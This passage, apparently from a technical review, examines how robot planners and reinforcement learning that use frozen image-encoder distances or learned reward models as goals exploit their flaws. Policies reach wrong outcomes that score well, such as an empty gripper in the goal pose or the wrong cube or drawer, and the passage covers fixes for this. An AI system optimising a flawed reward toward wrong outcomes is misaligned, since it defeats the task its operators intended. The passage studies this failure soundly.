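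Adding proprioception also improved planning consistently. Without it, a simulated arm would get close to its goal and then move back and forth, because small movements near the goal hardly changed the image embedding. Comparisons with DINO-WM therefore need to state whether it used proprioception. *LeWorldModel* leaves proprioception out by default to make its comparison fair.

Terver and colleagues combined their best design choices into a new planner, which used DINOv3, and tested it against DINO-WM and a retrained V-JEPA 2-AC. On real robot video, they scored each system by how closely its planned actions matched the recorded ones. The new planner scored 48.2, V-JEPA 2-AC 42.9 and DINO-WM 39.4. In the simulated kitchen, V-JEPA 2-AC placed objects successfully 33.1 per cent of the time and the new planner 30.7 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. A system built on video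 features can compete with one built on DINO features, even though the video encoders did worse when the rest of the design was the same.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPS*, compared fifteen public encoders by training a small network to read object positions from each encoder's frozen features. V-JEPA 2's error was 12 per cent lower than DINOv2's, although the V-JEPA 2 encoder was larger. CLIP's error was 27 per cent higher than DINOv2's. Terver and colleagues, by contrast, found that V-JEPA 2 did worse than DINOv2 when used for planning. The studies differ in many details, but the two results are compatible, since a trained network can pick out information that has little effect on the distance between features. Liu and colleagues' own encoder, also called ALPS, matched V-JEPA 2's error at a much smaller size, and planning with it worked as well as or better than planning with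 the leading encoders on PushT, Wall and Granular.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of features the planner compares. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) keeps DINOv2 or a similar encoder frozen but trains a second encoder on top, which compresses each patch to 32 numbers and is meant to discard details that don't matter for the task. *Causal-JEPA* replaces patches with features for whole objects and reports comparable planning performance with 1 per cent as many input features. If that result holds more widely, the advantage of patch features over a single vector comes more from keeping objects and their positions distinct than from having more numbers.

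## Wrong outcomes that score well under search and reinforcement learning

Recorded attempts leave open how well a frozen distance holds up once a planner or reinforcement learning searches for high scores.

### Giving the planner more candidates

Ma and colleagues tested frozen encoders with a larger search in the simulated kitchen where planning with VIP had solved about 30 per cent of the tasks. They raised the number of action sequences tried at each step above the usual 32 for VIP and the two strongest alternatives, R3M and a ResNet trained on photographs.

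With more candidates, VIP's success rate rose steadily to 44 per cent, or about 48 of 108 runs, while R3M and ResNet often did worse. Ma and colleagues call this decline reward hacking. They attribute it to local minima in the distance function that are unrelated to task progress and that a stronger planner finds more easily.

Prediction errors cannot explain the decline, because the planner ran every candidate in the simulator itself. The success rate was cumulative, so a run counted as a success once it reached the goal, even if the arm later drifted away. The decline therefore means that more search for a low distance made the planner less likely to reach the goal at all.

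With several encoders, the robot ended further from its goal pose than it started, even at the usual budget. Those encoders sometimes gave a better score to an arm that had moved away from the photographed pose, although the arm is usually one of the largest things in the picture. This failure is different from holding an empty gripper in the photographed pose.

"Reward hacking" may be too strong a term for some of these failures. The planner looked only 12 steps ahead, so a bump in the embedding distance to the goal could trap the arm in a state that scored poorly. Looking further ahead might free the arm, but it would not help if a wrong outcome scored better than a real success. The success rates do not distinguish between these two causes of failure.

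The training data do not explain VIP's advantage. Ma and colleagues ran the same test with MoCo and MAE, two encoders trained on the same human videos by other methods. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, also improved with more search but stayed far below VIP. MAE used a different network architecture, so its gap with VIP is harder to attribute to the training method than R3M's is.

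### What a rising curve leaves open

A success rate that rises with more search can still fall later. Suppose one candidate in 100 completes the task, and one in 1,000 reaches a wrong state that the encoder places even nearer to the goal. If the planner always picks the candidate with the lowest distance, it succeeds only when the batch contains at least one success and none of the wrong states:

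| Candidates | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 32 | 27% |
| 256 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

A researcher who stopped at 256 candidates would see only improvement. The kitchen test shows that the choice of encoder matters a great deal, and that the planner encountered fewer harmful errors with VIP than with R3M at the budgets tested. It does not show that VIP is safe at every budget, and even at VIP's best success rate, more than half of the runs failed.

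VIP's rewards also worked well on a real arm, but under much less optimization pressure. Ma and colleagues trained policies on about 20 demonstrations per task and gave more weight to the recorded movements with high VIP reward. In 10 trials per task, the arm closed a drawer 10 times (5 without the weights), pushed a bottle into place 9 times (5 without), put a toy melon on a plate 6 times (1 without) and folded a towel 9 times (2 without). The reward was clearly informative, but it was only used to weight movements already in the recordings, so the policy could not search during training for new states that scored well by mistake.

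### An arm in the right pose without the cube

In *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024) show an arm that has matched its pose in the goal image without picking up the cube. A network trained with VIP's loss gave this state a high value. They report that reinforcement learning agents tend to find such states because these are easier to reach than the real goal.

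Biza and colleagues started from CLIP's weights, trained the network on kitchen videos using the LIV method, and then fine-tuned it with VIP's loss on videos of the task itself. The network compared images by cosine similarity instead of straight-line distance. Because it was not the released VIP encoder, the error is not direct evidence of how often that encoder fails. But the network's training included successful attempts at the task, so unfamiliar images alone are unlikely to explain the error.

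In one version of the experiment, Biza and colleagues fine-tuned the network on demonstrations and then froze it, so the reward stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. The agent learned only one of four simulated tasks.

They then kept fine-tuning the network on the agent's new attempts as well as the demonstrations, still using only VIP's loss. The agent again learned only one task, probably because VIP's loss treats a failed attempt as another example of reaching a goal. Nothing in the loss requires the failed ending to look different from a successful one.

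### Failed endings as negative examples

The method that Biza and colleagues propose, Goal-Contrastive Rewards, supplies the missing comparison:

1. Fine-tune the network on videos of successful attempts.
2. Let the robot practise, and use a separate signal to decide whether each attempt succeeded.
3. Store the last frames of failed attempts in a buffer that keeps up with the robot's recent behaviour.
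4. Train the network to give successful endings similar embeddings and to separate them from the failed endings, while continuing to apply VIP's loss.
5. Use the updated network to reward further practice, and repeat.

The simplest version of the training loss is

L = L_VIP − S(g, g′) + S(g, n),

where g and g′ are the endings of two successful attempts, n is the ending of a failed one and S is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. Suppose the two successes have a similarity of 0.90 and an empty gripper in the right pose has a similarity of 0.95 with the goal. The last two terms then add up to 0.05. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.20, they add up to −0.70. VIP's loss can then pass the correction back to the movements that led to the failure.

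The robot's reward at each step is the success signal plus the change in (S + 1)/2, where S is now the similarity between the camera image and the goal. If an attempt starts at a similarity of 0, reaching the empty-gripper pose earns 0.475 before the correction and 0.10 after it.

In the simulated tasks, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, far more than it can get by holding an empty gripper in the photographed pose. Picking up the cube is the better policy, but the agent usually finds the empty-gripper pose first. To try again, the arm has to leave that pose, which lowers the similarity and gives a negative reward. Adding a correct success signal to a flawed distance therefore does not help much if the distance keeps the robot from ever finding a success.

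### Results by task

Biza and colleagues ran each simulated task four times, using 20 videos of successful attempts for the first three tasks and 100 for the last:

| Task | VIP's loss only, frozen or updated | Goal-Contrastive Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a small cube | Not learned | 4 of 4 runs |
| Lift a cube | Learned | 4 of 4 runs |
| Move a can | Not learned | 4 of 4 runs |
| Stack blocks | Not learned | 1 of 4 runs |

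Agents that received only the success signal, or a reward from one of several earlier methods, also generally learned just the second task. The first two tasks are nearly the same, but the cube looks smaller in the first. Biza and colleagues suspect that the other rewards depended on the robot's movements rather than on the cube.

The new reward also helped a learner that had demonstrations with recorded actions. With 20 demonstrations and the new reward, the learner solved the can and stacking tasks in all four runs. With the success signal alone, it never succeeded at either, even with 100 demonstrations. With the new reward and 110 demonstrations, it solved a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, in two of four runs. It only occasionally succeeded at a task with a coffee machine. On the two cube tasks, the new reward helped a lot with one demonstration but little with five, when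 the success signal was enough. The new reward seems to help most when success is hard to find.

In experiments on real robots, a Spot quadruped learned to open a drawer with its arm, and a Franka arm learned to pick up a plush toy and to open a kettle by pressing a button. Each task took one to two hours to learn, and the success signal alone was not enough for the robots to learn them. Biza and colleagues did not test VIP's loss alone on these tasks, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the failed endings.

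The drawer runs also show that an unexpected solution is not necessarily a wrong outcome. In separate runs, the robot learned to open the drawer by grasping the handle, pulling from the top, hooking a finger through the handle or pulling from below. A learner that relied on the demonstrated actions always grasped the handle.

### What the correction costs

In Goal-Contrastive Rewards, the reward changes during training, although freezing was meant to keep it fixed. The same image can receive a high reward early in training and a low one later, so rewards stored from earlier attempts go out of date. Reward shaping also loses its classical guarantee because the potential changes throughout training.

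The method also needs a success detector for each task, which a goal image was supposed to make unnecessary. In simulation, Biza and colleagues read success directly from the simulator. For the real drawer, they added a side camera and used two vision models to check whether the drawer's visible area had grown. They used the same models to check the plush toy's height in the image, and asked GPT-4o whether the kettle was open.

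The detector's mistakes affect the training examples as well as the bonus. If it mistakes a failure for a success, the robot collects the bonus and the ending never becomes a negative example. If it misses a success, training pushes a correct ending away from the goal. The instructions for the kettle task told GPT-4o to answer "no" when unsure, which makes false successes less likely but missed successes more likely.

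Even a perfect detector can correct only failures that the robot has already made, so a new kind of failure can score well until enough examples reach the buffer. The learned reward also used only one camera, so it could not distinguish outcomes that look the same from that angle.

### A frozen score that favoured the wrong cube

One test in CriticHack used a frozen encoder, the released LIV model, without any training on the task. Luo and colleagues used it to reward a simulated robot for placing a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a blue cube nearby. The reward was the similarity between the last camera image and the written instruction. The policy was a frozen network that turned random noise into movements, and training only changed how often it used each of 24 fixed noise sequences.

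Luo and colleagues trained the policy four times, twice each with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. They also trained it on the simulator's own record of success. The table gives the number of trials out of 64 in which the robot stacked each cube:

| Run | Red, before training | Red, trained on LIV | Red, trained on true success | Blue, before training | Blue, trained on LIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
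| PPO 1 | 20 | 6 | 63 | 21 | 46 |
| PPO 2 | 24 | 3 | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| GRPO 1 | 15 | 2 | 55 | 18 | 53 |
| GRPO 2 | 22 | 5 | 51 | 15 | 36 |

LIV's score rose in all four runs trained on it, but the robot stacked the red cube less often and the blue cube more often. Training on true success taught the robot the task but lowered LIV's score. This is worse than the trap in the cube-lifting task, where finding a real success would have solved the problem. Here a real success scored below the policy's starting average, so optimising the score better could only make the robot worse at the task.

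LIV training did not clearly increase wrong stacks in any of the four runs where the second cube was almost the same red as the first. It also did not increase wrong-object failures in six runs of a drawer-opening task. Success did not clearly improve in any of these ten comparisons either. In four of the drawer runs, the score rose by about 0.022, while the change in the number of successes ranged from −7 to +2 out of 64.

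These results concern goals given in words. A photograph of the red cube on the block would contain more information about the desired outcome, but Luo and colleagues did not test one as a goal. Still, neither freezing the encoder nor restricting the policy to 24 noise sequences prevented the robot from learning the wrong outcome.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

Most of CriticHack concerns Robometer and RoboReward-8B, two large models from 2026 that judge robot attempts. Each receives eight frames and the instruction. Robometer estimates the probability of success, and RoboReward gives a score from 1 to 5. Neither uses an embedding distance, but Luo and colleagues kept both frozen, so they are another test of whether a fixed reward can withstand optimisation.

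The task was to open the middle of several drawers. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed to open the middle drawer far enough but pulled the upper one more than 20 millimetres further open. Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded 17.2 per cent of the time and made this mistake 14.1 per cent of the time. Training all the weights that generate its movements changed these rates as follows:

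| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True progress in opening the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

An engineer who tracked only the success rate would conclude that Robometer was working and miss the rise in wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm. Training on Robometer raised success from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent, but it also raised wrong-object failures from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent. Training on the true reward raised success to 20.0 per cent and left wrong-object failures near their original level, at 10.0 per cent.

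Robometer also looked accurate in advance. In simulation, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85 per cent of the time. In most failures, the robot made little progress, and these were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure dropped to 54 per cent, close to chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training balances reward against staying close to the original policy, the best new policy makes an attempt more or less common according to

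new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the attempt's reward and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. On average, Robometer gave successes 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. As a rough illustration, if every attempt received the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-object failures from 14 to 23 per cent. Both would replace attempts that had achieved very little.

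Under mild optimisation, a wrong outcome can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than a success, as long as it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. The formula does not depend on how the reward is computed, so it should also apply to distances computed with a frozen encoder. The robot could learn to hold an empty gripper in the photographed pose even when the distance correctly ranks a real lift higher, if most early attempts score worse than both.

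Engineers can therefore check a reward before training by running the starting policy for a few hundred attempts, labeling the outcomes, and comparing the average reward for the wrong outcome with the average for the attempts it might replace. In nine studies that trained all the weights, this check correctly predicted whether the reward would increase wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. The check required 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But it can find only mistakes that the starting policy already makes, and reinforcement learning can introduce new ones.

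Luo and colleagues also corrected Robometer's reward without labelling any attempts. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object the instruction did not name back to its starting position, rendered the frames again and scored those instead. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing extra. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. This correction requires a simulator that can move the objects back.

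A goal image might reduce this problem, because it shows where every drawer should be. It would help only if the encoder gave enough weight to the upper drawer's position, which CriticHack did not test.

### False successes in other reward models

Tian and colleagues found similar errors in three other reward models: ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine. None of the three measures the distance to a goal embedding. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt high scores. In another, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

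Tian and colleagues scored existing recordings and did not train a policy on them, so their results identify errors that an optimiser could exploit but not how often it would. They reduced some of these errors by giving GVL examples of failure. Written descriptions of failures hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement with human judgements by about 8 per cent on simple tasks. When they also showed GVL how the reward should change during a failure, agreement improved by about 10 per cent on the hardest tasks.

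In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained policies by asking a general vision-language model whether a video showed a completed task and using its yes-or-no answer as the reward. In a simulated nut-assembly task, the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often answered yes as soon as the robot picked up the nut.

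Demo2Reward corrects this by rewriting the question before training begins. It cuts a few successful demonstrations into clips that stop at different points, so most clips show an unfinished task. A second vision-language model then proposes new instructions, and Demo2Reward keeps the version that makes the fewest mistakes on these clips, counting false successes far more heavily than missed real successes. On a can-moving task, the rate of false successes on the clips fell from 26.1 per cent to zero, but the rate at which the model recognised real successes also fell, from 100 to 68.8 per cent.

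Policies trained with the stricter question did better. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20 percentage points higher than with the original question, and about as high as with a hand-written reward. A missed success slows learning, but repeated false successes can teach the robot to stop early. Unlike Goal-Contrastive Rewards, Demo2Reward makes all its corrections before practice starts, so the reward stays fixed while the policy learns, and the method cannot correct a mistake that appears only after the robot starts exploring.

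Gumbsch and colleagues also compared their method with RoboCLIP, which does use embeddings. RoboCLIP rewards an attempt based on how similar its video embedding is to that of a demonstration. Policies trained on this reward had no meaningful success on the four simulated tasks in the comparison. The success rates don't show whether RoboCLIP rewarded the wrong behaviour or gave too little guidance.

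## Visual closeness and the travel needed to reach a goal

An embedding distance can keep a robot from its goal even when no wrong outcome scores better than the right one. The distance usually reflects how alike two images look, but a planner needs an estimate of how many actions separate two states. Suppose a ball rests against a wall and its target is directly on the other side. The current image and the goal image look almost the same, but the ball may have to take a long detour through a doorway.

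### Why a short-sighted planner stays put

Suppose the target is 4 units from the ball, on the other side of the wall, and the doorway is 10 units up from them. The ball moves one unit per action, so the route is 10 units up, 4 across and 10 down, or 24 actions. Suppose also that the encoder is ideal for this scene and outputs exactly the ball's two coordinates.

A planner that looks 5 actions ahead can leave the ball where it is, which keeps the distance at 4, or move it 5 units towards the doorway, which raises the distance to √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4. It leaves the ball where it is, and because nothing has changed, it makes the same choice at every later step. Going round scores better only if the planner looks at least 21 actions ahead, by which point the ball would be 3 units from its target. Better predictions or more candidates would not change the choice.

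Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that a planner can stall in this way with exact predictions and a perfect short search. In their example, the embedding of a state s is the point (s, s²), the goal is at s = 2, and each action can raise s by up to 1/8. The squared distance to the goal is

D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)².

At s = −1.5, D is 15.3. Five full actions along the only route to the goal bring s to −0.875 but raise D to 18.7, so the best five-action plan, judged by D, is to do nothing. D does not fall below its starting value until the 17th action.

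Simulated robot arms have the same difficulty. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* tested a planner that looked five steps ahead, used the simulator itself for prediction, and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from their target positions. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41 per cent when it was twenty steps away. Because the planner used true positions instead of an encoder, a perfect embedding of every object's position would not have prevented the drop. An arm often has to move its gripper away from the final pose to grasp something, and over a short horizon that move only increases the distance to the goal, so the planner scores it as worse.

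### Changes that cannot be undone

The distance ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ is symmetric, so it stays the same if the current image o and the goal image g trade places, but the number of actions needed to reach the goal often changes. For example, an arm can knock a block off a shelf with one push, but can't put it back if it can't reach the floor. The goal is therefore near when the block has to end up on the floor and unreachable when it has to end up back on the shelf, yet the distance is the same in both cases. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) proves that no symmetric norm can exactly represent travel that takes longer in one direction than the other.

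*Progress-JEPA* (2026) adds a directed term to the distance. If z is the current embedding and z* the goal embedding, the cost is

d(z, z*) = ‖s(z) − s(z*)‖ + maxₖ max(0, aₖ(z) − aₖ(z*)),

where s and a are sets of features that a small network learns from the number of steps between frames of expert recordings. Suppose one of the a features is 5 for a block on the floor and 0 for a block on the shelf. Going from floor to shelf then costs 5 more than going from shelf to floor. In manipulation tests, the planner uses a blend of this cost and the ordinary embedding distance.

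Many experiments on this subject use mazes in which a ball can always go back the way it came, so they cannot reveal errors caused by using a distance that is the same in both directions.

### Mapping the cost from real images

In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested whether frozen pretrained encoders give similar features to positions that look close together but are far apart by travel distance. They used two simulated scenes viewed from above. DotWall has two rooms separated by a wall with one doorway, and PointMaze is a U-shaped corridor. For a given goal image, they placed the ball at every position it could occupy, rendered the scene, and computed the mean squared difference between its features and the goal image's. This is essentially DINO-WM's cost, except that every image came from the simulator,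 so a world model's prediction errors could not affect the result.

They made these maps with both I-JEPA and DINOv2. The cost was often a good guide near the goal. Further away, it could be lower across the wall from the goal than along the route to it, or fail to drop as the ball approached the only opening. The severity of these errors varied with the goal and the encoder, but neither encoder consistently ranked positions by the travel needed to reach the goal. Both encoders were pretrained on outside images and kept frozen, so the maps are direct evidence of a fault in pretrained distances.

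The fault also affected planning. With frozen I-JEPA features and a learned world model, the planner succeeded in 21 of 25 DotWall trials when the ball started in the same room as its target, but in only 6 of 25 when the ball started in the other room. When the wall blocked the straight line to the target, it succeeded in 4 of 23.

### Teaching the distance from short trips

Mylonas and Spyropoulos corrected the cost without changing the encoder or the world model. They added an adapter, a small network that transforms each patch's features just before the planner compares them with the goal's. The adapter initially returns its input unchanged, so planning begins with the original cost. Training then proceeds outwards from each goal:

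1. Start the ball in a small square around the goal, where the original cost usually works, and let the planner run.
2. Take pairs of frames from the successful attempts, on the assumption that the later frame is closer to completing the task.
3. Train the adapter to give the later frame a lower cost than the earlier one.
4. Collect new attempts with the improved cost and train again, for three rounds in all.
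5. Enlarge the square and repeat until the starting positions cover the whole scene.

The loss for each pair is

max(0, m + c(later) − c(earlier)),

where c is the cost after the adapter and m is a margin. With a margin of 0.1, an earlier frame at 0.45 and a later one at 0.50 give a loss of 0.15. The loss reaches zero once the later frame's cost is 0.10 below the earlier one's.

A successful route can wander, so the method cuts out loops in which the ball returns to a place it has already visited. It also learns from failed attempts by looking for partial progress within them, whereas Goal-Contrastive Rewards pushes their endings away from the goal. A frame from a failed attempt that resembles frames on several successful routes ranks ahead of a frame that resembles none. Training never uses the length of the shortest route, but it requires labels showing which attempts succeeded.

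The final test used new goals and gave both costs the same starts, world models and planner settings:

| Trials | Original cost | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all | 27 of 50 (54%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| DotWall, target in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| PointMaze, all | 41 of 50 (82%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| PointMaze, detour needed | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

Only the cost function differed, so the original distance must have caused most of the failures. The frozen features also contained enough information for a small network to correct that distance.

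Mylonas and Spyropoulos then tested the adapter on four wall and doorway layouts that it had not trained on. When they compared pairs of positions, the one with the shorter route to the goal had the lower cost in 71.9 per cent of pairs with the original cost and 85.8 per cent with the adapter. For positions across the wall from the goal, the share rose from 48.5 per cent, about chance, to 77.1 per cent. The corrected cost therefore carried over to the new layouts, but the researchers did not run the planner there, so the result does not show that the robot would succeed.

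The training procedure may be hard to extend to robot arms. The DotWall adapter needed 6,121 attempts for a ball whose position takes two numbers to describe, and describing an arm and a block together takes more than six. If the starting positions must cover ten values of each number, two numbers require 100 starts and six require a million.

### What the embedding contains and what the distance uses

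Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, separately measured how much information about position an embedding contains and how much of that information is reflected in the distance between embeddings. The experiments used LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, a scene much like DotWall in which a dot moves between two rooms. LeWorldModel trains its encoder together with its world model, so the results are only indirect evidence about encoders pretrained on outside images.

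Singh encoded images of the dot in recorded positions and compared 7,140 pairs. The correlation between embedding distance and true distance was only 0.426. The average embedding distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.0 for positions 60 to 80 units apart, then barely changed. Beyond about 120 units it fell slightly, so a planner minimizing embedding distance could move away from a distant goal.

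A linear probe, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers fitted to predict position, did far better on the same embeddings. On 150 positions that Singh left out of the fitting, it had an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 units. LeWorldModel's official weights gave a similar contrast, with a correlation of 0.388 and a probe R² of 0.96.

A position, like the block's height in the lifting example, can be easy to recover from the 192 numbers and still have little effect on the distance, which weights them all equally. Suppose one number is 0.05 times the dot's position along a line, and the other 191 together add about 400 to the squared distance between any two images that are not close neighbours. The squared distance is then about 416 for positions 80 units apart and about 449 for positions 140 units apart, a difference of only 8 per cent.

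Accurate prediction does not guarantee a useful distance. Sommer and Schilling prove that two world models can both predict perfectly but differ in which of two goals is closer. Suppose the current embedding is (0, 0) and the goals are (1, 0) and (0, 2). Multiplying every first coordinate by 10 moves the first goal to (10, 0), so the second goal becomes closer. The transition model can be rescaled to match, so its predictions stay exact. Pretraining sets these scales in a frozen encoder, often without any information about the robot's actions.

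Singh next changed only the planner's cost function, keeping the encoder and transition model fixed. The goals were 100 steps away, and the planner looked 25 steps ahead. One new cost was the distance between the positions the probe recovered. Another came from a small network trained to predict how many steps separate two frames of a recording. The table also shows how much higher each cost is for two positions on opposite sides of the wall than for two positions the same distance apart in one room.

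| Planning cost | Extra charge for crossing the wall | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Squared embedding distance | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between recovered positions | 0% | 88% |
| Predicted number of steps | +24% | 98% |

The step-predicting network tracked straight-line distance less closely than the probe did, but it had learned to account for the extra travel caused by the wall. Its lead over the probe was only five successes in 50 trials, so chance may explain part of it. The gain from 26 to 88 per cent is much larger and came without any information about the wall.

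With the released LeWorldModel weights, the step-predicting network reached 34 per cent of goals, compared with 70 per cent for the probe and 14 per cent for the original distance. Singh attributes this to the released model's less accurate predictions, because a network fitted to real images becomes unreliable when the planner gives it predicted embeddings that look different. Further training on predicted embeddings only partly corrected the problem, and the 34 per cent figure includes that training.

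These experiments cover one simple scene, but similar errors occur when a robot handles objects. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) replayed two plans for moving a cube and encoded the real final images with LeWorldModel. The plan that left the cube 10 centimetres from its goal had a cost of 207, while the plan that left it 1.5 centimetres away, which counted as a success, had a higher cost of 345. In another case, the costs computed from the real images ranked the plans correctly, but prediction errors reversed the order. Zeng and colleagues chose these examples from failed attempts, so the examples do not show how common either error is.

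### Measuring distance through known states

One way to correct the distance is to measure it only through regions of the embedding space that contain real states. For example, if the embeddings of all possible states form a horseshoe, its ends may be 2 units apart in a straight line but 30 units apart along the curve, and the robot has to follow the curve.

You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, estimate the longer distance with a graph. They encode a sample of training images and link two embeddings if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The cost of a plan is then the length of the shortest path through these links from its predicted embedding to the goal. The method needs no further training. Like Singh, they tested it on LeWorldModel, whose encoder trains with the world model. These are the success rates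 for the most distant goals:

| Task | Steps to the goal | Straight-line cost | Graph cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 75 | 27% | 95% |
| Reacher | 100 | 81% | 100% |
| Cube | 100 | 35% | 51% |
| PushT | 100 | 13% | 28% |

The graph might also help a planner by penalising predictions unlike any training image. To check this, You and colleagues kept the graph's points but measured straight-line distances between them. Success in TwoRoom rose only to 41 per cent, so most of the gain came from following the links. When the simulator replaced the transition model, planning with straight-line distance reached 19 per cent of these goals, and planning with graph distance reached all of them. Giving the straight-line planner four times as many candidates raised its success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

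The graph helped less on Cube and PushT, even with exact predictions. You et al. suggest that contact is part of the reason. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks much like one holding it, so the graph may place the two states side by side even though only one allows a lift. The links also have no direction, so the graph cannot represent irreversible changes.

Using DINOv2 or another encoder pretrained on outside images, which You and colleagues did not test, would add a further risk. The graph works only if neighbouring embeddings belong to states that are a few actions apart. If an encoder gave nearly the same embedding to a ball on either side of a thin wall, the graph could link the two states, and any path could then use that link to cross the wall.

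### Giving the planner nearer targets

Another option is to keep the distance but use it only over short ranges, where it tends to work. V-JEPA 2-AC did this when its users supplied intermediate photographs for picking up and placing an object. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* tests the idea with frozen encoders pretrained on outside images or video. On 16 simulated tasks, a planner using V-JEPA 2.1 and looking five steps ahead succeeded 30 per cent of the time when it aimed at the final image, and 76 per cent when it aimed at a series of targets, each five steps ahead. When it aimed at the final image but looked thirty steps ahead, it succeeded 47 per cent of the time with the same amount of computation, and 52 per cent with six times as much.

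Nearer targets also helped with DINOv2 and VideoMAEv2. However, the targets came from an expert's solution to the same episode, which a user with one photograph could not provide. The planner still had to choose the right actions, and in an earlier comparison it succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time when it had the same targets but an untrained transition model.

Liu and colleagues take intermediate targets from old recordings. At each decision, their method finds a recorded segment whose first frame resembles the current image and whose last frame resembles the goal, then aims for the frame five actions after the segment's start. They tested it with LeWorldModel's encoder on goals 100 to 150 actions away. Average success over four tasks rose from 9.2 to 59.8 per cent with the same world model and search budget. Two rounds of search towards a nearer target beat 30 rounds towards the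 final goal on every task. On PushT, all 89 successful attempts moved away from the goal at some point.

Recordings help this method only if they contain something like the right route. Liu and colleagues also gave the method the number of actions between the start and the goal in the original recording, which a user would not normally know. Simply replaying the actions from the closest recording succeeded 83.0 per cent of the time, so the tasks did not always require much planning. After a small disturbance at the start, replay succeeded 65.6 per cent of the time, and using the world model to choose among eight recorded action sequences raised this to 72.3 per cent.

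### Straightening trajectories

If a robot's path bends sharply in the embedding space, the straight-line distance between two states understates the number of steps between them. For example, a path through (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) takes three steps but ends only 1 unit from where it began. If all three steps pointed the same way, it would end 3 units away.

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, train for straighter paths by adding the loss

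1 − cos(zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, zₜ₊₂ − zₜ₊₁),

where zₜ is the embedding at step t. The loss is 0 when two successive changes point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues applied it both to a new encoder that trained with the world model and to a small trainable projector on top of frozen DINOv2. The projector reduces each patch from 384 numbers to 8. Its tests bear directly on encoders pretrained on outside images, although the planner measures distance after the projector rather than between the original features.

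These are the success rates with DINOv2 patches when the planner could look again after each action:

| Environment | DINOv2 alone | With projector | With straightened projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 77% | 91% | 100% |
| U-shaped maze | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Medium maze | 77% | 97% | 99% |
| PushT | 66% | 79% | 85% |

Training a projector to make prediction easier accounts for much of the improvement. Straightening made the clearest difference in the U-shaped maze, where it raised success from 44 to 94 per cent when the planner carried out its whole plan without new observations. Straightened distances in a maze also closely tracked the number of steps to the target, although those distances came from the new encoder rather than from DINOv2.

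The benefit did not extend to distant goals on PushT. With goals 50 steps away, the straightened projector succeeded 24 per cent of the time and plain DINOv2 27 per cent. *LeWorldModel* suggests the same limit. Its PushT trajectories become straighter during training without a loss for straightness, yet minimising straight-line distance reached only 13 per cent of the most distant PushT goals in the graph experiments, even with exact predictions. The straightening loss compares only neighbouring steps, so a path can still curve gradually back towards its start.

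*Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* also accounts for the robot's actions. Its loss encourages the angle between two embedding changes to match the angle between the actions that caused them, so opposite actions should move the embedding in opposite directions. With 128 candidates per round, this raised success by up to 12.6 percentage points over LeWorldModel with ordinary straightening. The encoder in that comparison was again trained together with the world model.

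### Training predictions to fit the cost

In *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation*, Chahe, Cai and Zhou (2026) keep the pretrained encoder and the distance fixed, and train the transition model so that the distance ranks its predictions correctly. Their system uses frozen DINOv2 features to steer a wheeled robot towards the view in a goal image. During training, they add different amounts of noise to a recorded series of actions. The loss rises if one noisy series strays further from the recorded path than another but does not have a sufficiently higher cost.

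The average error in the planned heading fell from 20.3 degrees with their version of DINO-WM to 7.6 degrees. A different way of feeding in actions and training on longer predictions had already reduced the error to 9.1 degrees, so the ranking loss accounts for only the last 1.5 degrees. The ranking loss also treats the recorded path as the correct one, so training raises the cost of any other route round an obstacle, even one that ends in the same place.

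### Learning a new distance

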